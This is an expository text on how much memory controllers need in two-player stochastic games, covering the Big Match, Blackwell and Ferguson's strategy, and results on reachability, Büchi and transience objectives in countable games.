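A stochastic game is an MDP with a second player, an opponent who makes some of the choices and tries to make the controller lose. In finite games where the players take turns, the controller still needs no memory for the standard objectives. It can need a great deal when both players move at the same time or when the opponent has infinitely many moves. Against an opponent with infinitely many moves, a controller with a step counter and finite memory can fail completely even if it only has to reach a target once.

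### Turns, simultaneous moves and hidden memory

In a *turn-based* game, every state belongs to the controller, the opponent or chance. In a *concurrent* game, both players pick an action at the same time, and the pair of actions determines the probabilities of the next state. Turn-based games are concurrent games where at most one player has a choice in each state.

In a stochastic game, the value of a state is the supremum of the winning probabilities that the controller can guarantee against every opponent. An ε-optimal strategy must come within ε of the value even if the opponent knows the strategy in advance. This is why the controller usually has to randomise in concurrent games.

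The opponent knows the controller's strategy but not the results of its coin tosses. If the controller updates its memory at random, it matters whether the opponent can see the current mode. Memory is *public* if the opponent can see it and *private* if not. Suppose the controller tosses a coin after every round to set its mode to "left" or "right", and uses that door in the next round. The opponent guesses the door correctly half the time if the mode is private and every time if it is public. A step counter is public because the opponent can count too. Any other memory with deterministic updates is also public, because the opponent can compute the mode from the moves it sees.

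### From one player to two in finite games

In finite turn-based parity games, both players have optimal MD strategies. *Optimal deterministic stationary strategies in perfect-information stochastic games with global preferences* (Gimbert and Zielonka, 2016) derives results of this kind from results about MDPs. Suppose that, for a given payoff, optimal MD strategies exist in every finite MDP, whether the controller or the opponent makes all the choices. Then both players have optimal MD strategies in every finite turn-based game with that payoff.

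The proof uses the same induction as the proof of Gimbert's theorem for one player. It divides the controller's moves in some state s into two groups. G₀ and G₁ are the games where the controller may use only the first or only the second group in s. By the induction hypothesis, the opponent has optimal MD strategies τ₀ and τ₁ for these games. Suppose the value of s is at least as high in G₀ as in G₁. The controller can guarantee this value in the full game by using only the first group in s, so it remains to show that the opponent can prevent it from getting more.

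The opponent uses one bit to remember which group the controller used on the last visit to s, and plays τ₀ or τ₁ accordingly. Fixing this strategy turns the game into a finite MDP for the controller, whose states include the bit. By assumption, the controller has an optimal MD strategy there. The controller's next move from s resets the bit, so its old value doesn't matter in s, and the MD strategy can pick the same move on every visit. In a play that starts in s, the controller then uses only one group and the opponent plays only the matching strategy, so the controller gets at most the larger of the two values. A further argument covers the other starting states.

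The controller now has an optimal MD strategy, but the opponent's strategy still uses one bit of memory. Repeating the argument with the players' roles exchanged gives the opponent an optimal MD strategy too. These two strategies are optimal against each other, as are any two optimal strategies of the two players.

Gimbert and Zielonka prove a separate version for games without chance, which covers some objectives that the main theorem does not. For example, the objective that the highest colour seen at *any* time is even requires no memory in games without chance, but can require it when there is chance. Suppose a coin toss sends the run through colour 1 or colour 3. The controller can then visit colour 2, or take a gamble that leads to colour 4 or colour 5 with probability 1/2 each. After colour 1 it should visit colour 2, which wins with certainty, and after colour 3 it should gamble.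 This strategy uses one bit of memory and wins with probability 3/4, while a strategy without memory wins with probability 1/2.

Patricia Bouyer and co-authors later proved a similar theorem for finite memory. Their theorem requires a memory structure that depends only on the objective and works in every one-player process.

### The Big Match

Even very small concurrent games can require memory. The standard example is the Big Match, which Dean Gillette introduced in 1957. *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2018) describes it as a guessing game. In every round, the controller hides one or two pebbles and the opponent guesses the number. The controller loses a point if the guess is right and wins one if it is wrong. Once the controller hides one pebble, both players must repeat their choices from that round forever.

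| | Opponent guesses one | Opponent guesses two |
|---|---|---|
| **Controller hides one** | −1 in every round from now on | +1 in every round from now on |
| **Controller hides two** | +1 in this round | −1 in this round |

The payoff is the expected long-run average. If the opponent tosses a fair coin for every guess, the controller gets 0 whatever it does, so the value is at most 0. The controller can come as close to 0 as it likes, but simple strategies guarantee no more than −1, the worst possible result:

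- **No memory.** Suppose the controller hides one pebble with the same probability p in every round. If p is 0, the opponent always guesses two. If p is positive, the opponent always guesses one, and with probability 1 the controller eventually hides one pebble and gets −1 forever.
- **A step counter.** Let p_n be the probability of hiding one pebble in round n. If the sum of the p_n is infinite, the opponent always guesses one. If it is finite, the opponent guesses one until the remaining p_n sum to at most 0.01, and two from then on. The controller then gets −1 with probability at least 0.99.
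- **Finite memory.** The opponent first guesses one with probability 0.99 and two with probability 0.01 in every round. With probability 1, either the controller eventually hides one pebble or its memory reaches a mode from which it will never do so, whatever the opponent guesses. The opponent waits until one of these has happened with probability 0.99, then guesses two forever. The controller gets −1 with probability at least 0.98, and smaller numbers bring this as close to 1 as desired.

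In 1968, David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found a good strategy. Let T be the controller's total so far, and let N be a fixed whole number. The controller hides one pebble with probability

1/(N + T + 1)²

For N = 99, this probability is 1/10,000 in the first round. It falls when the controller is ahead and rises when the controller is behind, reaching 1 at a total of −99.

If the opponent always guesses one, the total keeps rising, and the probability that the controller ever hides one pebble is only 1/100. If it never does, its average payoff is +1. If the opponent always guesses two, the total keeps falling, so the controller eventually hides one pebble and gets +1 forever.

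To see why no mixture of guesses does much better, let m = N + T and assign the number −1/(m + 1) to the current position. Suppose the opponent guesses one. With probability 1/(m + 1)² the controller ends up with −1, and otherwise m rises by 1. The expected new number is

−1/(m + 1)² − (1 − 1/(m + 1)²) · 1/(m + 2) = −1/(m + 1)

If the opponent guesses two, either the controller ends up with +1 or m falls by 1, and the expected number is again −1/(m + 1), except when m = 0, where guessing two is better for the controller. So the expected number never falls below its initial value of −1/(N + 1). If the controller never hides one pebble, its total stays above −N, so the lim inf of its average is at least 0, which is more than the negative number assigned to the position. The expected payoff is therefore at least −1/(N + 1), or −0.01 for N = 99.

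Since this strategy depends only on the total so far, a reward counter is enough. A step counter and finite memory each fail on their own, and whether they are enough together was a long-standing open problem. Hansen and colleagues proved that a step counter and two memory modes suffice. *Absorbing games with a clock and two bits of memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2021) extends the result to all *absorbing games*, in which certain pairs of actions can fix all future payoffs. A step counter and three memory modes are enough there.

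Without a step counter, the memory has to grow, but it can grow slowly. Keeping a running total over T rounds takes about log T bits. *The Big Match in Small Space* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Koucký, 2016) gives ε-optimal strategies for absorbing games that need only on the order of log log T bits.

*Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025) points out that the earlier low-memory strategies all depend on private memory, where the opponent cannot see the current mode. It reduces the memory needed for near-optimal average payoffs in all stochastic games, not only absorbing ones.

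### One strategy for every starting state

*Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2022) studies how far Ornstein's theorem extends to games. For one player, the theorem gives a single MD strategy that is ε-optimal for reachability from every state. In a game where both players have finitely many actions in every state, the controller has a memoryless ε-optimal strategy for each starting state. This strategy may need to randomise, but in finitely branching turn-based games it can be MD. However, there may be no single memoryless strategy that is ε-optimal from every starting state.

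The counterexample is a version of the Big Match on the numbers 0, 1, 2, …, where the controller wins by reaching 0. In each round, the controller chooses to stop or go on, while the opponent picks "down" or "up".

| | Opponent picks down | Opponent picks up |
|---|---|---|
| **Controller stops** | The controller loses | The controller wins |
| **Controller goes on** | The position falls by 1 | The position rises by 1 |

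From position x, the controller can adapt Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy by replacing the total with x minus the current position. For N = 99, this strategy wins with probability at least 0.495 from every starting position. The value of position x is (x + 2)/(2x + 2), which is 0.75 for x = 1 and tends to 1/2 as x grows.

The strategy depends on where the controller started, so at position 900 it stops with probability 1/10,000 if it started there, but 1/40,000 if it started at 1,000. A memoryless controller must stop at position i with the same probability f(i) wherever it started. If the sum of all f(i) is finite, the opponent always picks "up", and a controller that starts far out is unlikely ever to stop. If the sum is infinite, the opponent always picks "down", and a controller that starts far out almost certainly stops before reaching 0 and so loses. In both cases, the probability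 of winning tends to 0 as the starting position increases.

This example does not need simultaneous moves. In a turn-based version by Kiefer and colleagues, the controller first announces its probability of stopping, the opponent replies, and chance then decides whether the controller stops. Even with finite branching, no memoryless strategy is good from every starting state.

Ornstein's method of fixing the moves state by state fails here because the opponent can raise the value. Suppose the controller starts at 1,000 with N = 99 and the opponent keeps picking "up". With probability 0.33, the controller stops before position 1,098 and wins. Otherwise it reaches 1,098, where its strategy guarantees only a 1/4 chance of winning, although the value is about 1/2. This is acceptable for a play that started at 1,000, because the early wins bring the overall chance of winning to about 0.495 (0.33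 + 0.67 · 0.25), but the same moves are bad for a play that starts at 1,098. In an MDP, the expected value cannot rise during a run, so a near-optimal strategy rarely reaches states where it falls far short of the value.

One public bit is enough. Kiefer and colleagues make two copies of every state, one for each value of the bit, and every play starts in a first copy. When they fix a strategy for a starting state, they use the second copies to hold its moves for the other states that are still free. They leave the first copies of those states free until a later round, when they fix moves designed for plays that start there. If a play enters a first copy whose moves are already fixed, the player can follow them with little loss. The loss in round i is at most ε/2^i, so the total loss is at most ε from every starting state.

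### An opponent with infinitely many moves

If the opponent has infinitely many moves, the controller may be unable to guarantee a win by any fixed deadline. Suppose the opponent picks a number n and play then takes n steps to reach the target. The controller always wins, but for every deadline the opponent can pick a larger n. The proof of Ornstein's theorem begins by restricting the process to the states reachable within some number of steps, so it does not apply to these games.

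Replacing the infinite choice with a ladder does not help either, because an opponent who climbs the ladder forever wins.

Kiefer and colleagues build a turn-based game where the controller can reach the target with probability 1. But if the controller's strategy uses only a step counter and finite private memory, the opponent can push that probability arbitrarily close to 0. The controller never has more than two moves to choose from.

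In this version of the turn-based Big Match on the numbers, the opponent first picks the starting position x. If the controller loses, the play returns to this choice instead of ending. A controller that remembers x can win each attempt with probability at least 1/4 within some number of steps. If it has not won by then, it stops with certainty at its next decision, which either wins or starts a new attempt. The probability that it has not won after n attempts is at most (3/4)^n, so it wins with probability 1. Against a memoryless controller, the opponent picks a start for the n-th attempt so distant that the controller wins that attempt with probability at most ε/2^n. The controller then wins overall with probability at most ε.

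A step counter might help the controller, so the opponent is now allowed to wait any finite number of steps before each of the controller's decisions. Let f(i, t) be the probability that the controller stops at position i at time t. For each i, f(i, t) comes arbitrarily close to some number f(i) at arbitrarily late times. At each position i, the opponent waits until f(i, t) is within a small margin of f(i), and the margins have a finite sum over all i. The controller then does hardly better than a memoryless controller that stops at each position i with probability f(i).

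**Nested games.** Let G₁ be the game with delays. In G₂, the controller must win a copy of G₁ before each decision in the outer game, and the opponent picks where this copy starts. In G₃, the copies are of G₂, and so on. The controller still wins with probability 1 with unlimited memory, but k memory modes are not enough for G_k, even with a step counter.

The reason is that the controller needs its memory for the inner game but must also carry information through it for the outer game. Suppose it has k + 1 modes in G_(k+1). For each position i, let α_i be the probability that it stops after the inner game or fails to win the inner game, in its least favourable mode for the opponent and at late times chosen by the opponent. The opponent can try to make this probability large. There are two cases:

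- **The sum of the α_i is infinite.** The opponent always picks "down" in the outer game. It does not know the controller's mode, so it guesses, and is right with probability 1/(k + 1). This divides the α_i by at most k + 1, so their sum is still infinite, and from a distant start the controller almost certainly fails.
- **The sum of the α_i is finite.** The opponent always picks "up". In every state of the inner game, there is some mode in which the controller will stop afterwards with only a small probability, whatever happens in between. If the controller ever uses such a mode, it is unlikely to win at this position, and the sum of these probabilities is small from a distant start. If it avoids these modes, it has only k modes left in each state of the inner game, so the opponent can make it lose there.

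At the start, the opponent picks k and sends the play into G_k. However much finite memory the controller has, the opponent can pick a k for which G_k is too deep for that memory to be enough.

If the opponent chooses among infinitely many actions only finitely often in every play, one public bit is enough for ε-optimal strategies. Without memory, the controller can fail even if the opponent makes only one such choice. For example, suppose the opponent picks the starting state in the Big Match on the numbers and a loss is final. The value is at least 1/2, but the opponent can bring a memoryless controller's chance of winning as close to 0 as it likes.

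The next table summarises Kiefer and colleagues' results for reachability. "Unbounded memory" means that a step counter and finite private memory are not always enough.

| Goal for the controller | Turn-based, finite branching | Concurrent, finite action sets | Opponent has infinitely many moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-optimal from a given start | MD | Memoryless randomised | Unbounded memory |
| ε-optimal from every start | One public bit | One public bit, randomised | Unbounded memory |
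| Winning with probability 1, if possible | MD | Memoryless randomised | Unbounded memory |
| Optimal, if possible | Step counter and one public bit | Unbounded memory | Unbounded memory |

A simple example explains the entry for optimal strategies in concurrent games. Chance picks a number i with probability 1/2^i. The opponent can then let the controller win with probability 1 − 1/2^i or send it to the bottom of the ladder from the first section, where stepping off at rung j wins with probability 1 − 1/2^j. An optimal controller has to climb to rung i or higher, or the opponent gains by sending it there. The play reaches the bottom at the same time for every i, so a step counter does not help. With finitely many modes, the controller's best chance of winning from the bottom is some number below 1, which is too low once i is large enough. For example, 0.999 is too low for i = 10, where the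 controller needs at least 1,023/1,024.

### Visiting a goal infinitely often

In MDPs, Büchi objectives need a step counter and one bit only if there are infinitely many states. When two players move simultaneously, a handful of states is enough to make this memory necessary. *Strategy Complexity of Büchi and Transience Objectives in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a simplified version of a game called the Bad Match, in which both players choose 0 or 1 in every round and the controller has to visit a goal infinitely often.

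| | Opponent plays 0 | Opponent plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Controller plays 0** | The goal, then the next round | No goal, then the next round |
| **Controller plays 1** | A permanent loss | The goal, then the next round |

To visit the goal once, the controller can play 1 with probability 0.01 in every round. If the opponent always plays 1, the controller reaches the goal with probability 1. When the opponent first plays 0, the controller either has already reached the goal or reaches it in that round with probability 0.99. To visit the goal infinitely often, the controller can halve the probability of playing 1 after every visit. The total risk then stays small, and the value is 1.

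This strategy has to remember the number of visits. If the controller uses only a step counter or only finite memory, the opponent can bring the controller's chance of winning arbitrarily close to 0, for the same reasons as in the Big Match. Playing 1 corresponds to hiding one pebble in that game.

With a step counter and one bit, the controller can divide time into phases whose lengths are fixed in advance. Suppose it accepts a total loss of 0.02. In the first phase, it plays 1 with probability 0.005 until it reaches the goal. If the phase lasts 1,060 rounds, an opponent who always plays 1 keeps it from reaching the goal with probability below 0.005. The risks of a permanent loss and of a missed goal add up to at most 0.01. Once the controller has reached the goal, it sets its bit and plays 0 until the phase ends, which carries no risk. The next phase is longer and has half the allowed loss.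 As in the chain of trees, the bit prevents the controller from taking the risk again after it has succeeded.

Kiefer and colleagues prove that a step counter and one public bit are enough for ε-optimal Büchi strategies in all countable concurrent games where the opponent has finitely many actions in each state. A single strategy works from every starting state, and it can be deterministic if the game is turn-based. This upper bound on memory was new even for finite concurrent games.

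This follows from a result that one public bit is enough for the combination of Büchi and Transience. Adding the step count to the state makes every play transient, so one public bit is also enough for the Büchi objective in the enlarged game.

The proof for MDPs involves planning which goal states a run will probably visit within a given distance. In a game, the opponent influences which ones it visits, so Kiefer and colleagues go through the states one at a time instead.

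They also construct a turn-based version of the Bad Match with infinitely many states and a single goal state, and prove that a step counter alone fails there too. It is an open question whether a step counter alone can fail in an MDP with a single goal state. The chain of trees does not settle this because it has infinitely many goal states.

### Transience with a leak

Kiefer and colleagues prove that when the objective in these games is transience alone, the controller has a memoryless strategy that is ε-optimal from every state, and that this strategy can be deterministic in turn-based games.

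The construction first adds a small leak to every action. The controller must also pick a rational number η strictly between 0 and 1, and with probability η the play falls into a losing sink. With unlimited memory, the controller can pick η = ε/2^n at step n, so that the total probability of falling into the sink is at most ε. The values therefore remain the same.

A memoryless controller has the same positive chance of falling into the sink on every visit to a given state, so if it returned to that state infinitely often, it would fall in with probability 1. Under a memoryless strategy, avoiding the sink is therefore equivalent to Transience, apart from a set of plays with probability 0. This turns a condition on infinitely many visits into a safety condition, which lets the proof fix the moves state by state while keeping nearly all of the value. Removing the leaks into the sink afterwards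 can only help the controller.

### What the opponent has to remember

The two players can need very different amounts of memory in the same game. The opponent in a Büchi game wants the play to visit the goal only finitely often, which is a co-Büchi objective. In finite concurrent games, the opponent has memoryless ε-optimal strategies, possibly randomised, while the controller may need a step counter and one bit of memory. Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux showed in 2022 that optimal co-Büchi strategies can still require infinite memory in these games.

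A player with a co-Büchi objective needs no memory in a finitely branching MDP, but may need more than a step counter and finite private memory in a countable game, even if the game is turn-based and finitely branching. To prove this, Kiefer and colleagues start from the reachability game with nested copies and count every state except the target as bad. They replace each choice among infinitely many options with a ladder whose rungs are not bad. The player who chooses on the ladder would lose by climbing it forever, because the run would then visit only finitely many bad states. The ladder therefore offers the same choices as before.

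In a Transience game, the opponent wants the play to visit some state infinitely often. This can also require more than a step counter and finite private memory, even with finite branching. Kiefer and colleagues prove this by replacing each infinite choice with a ladder with random moves up and down, as they did for Transience in MDPs.
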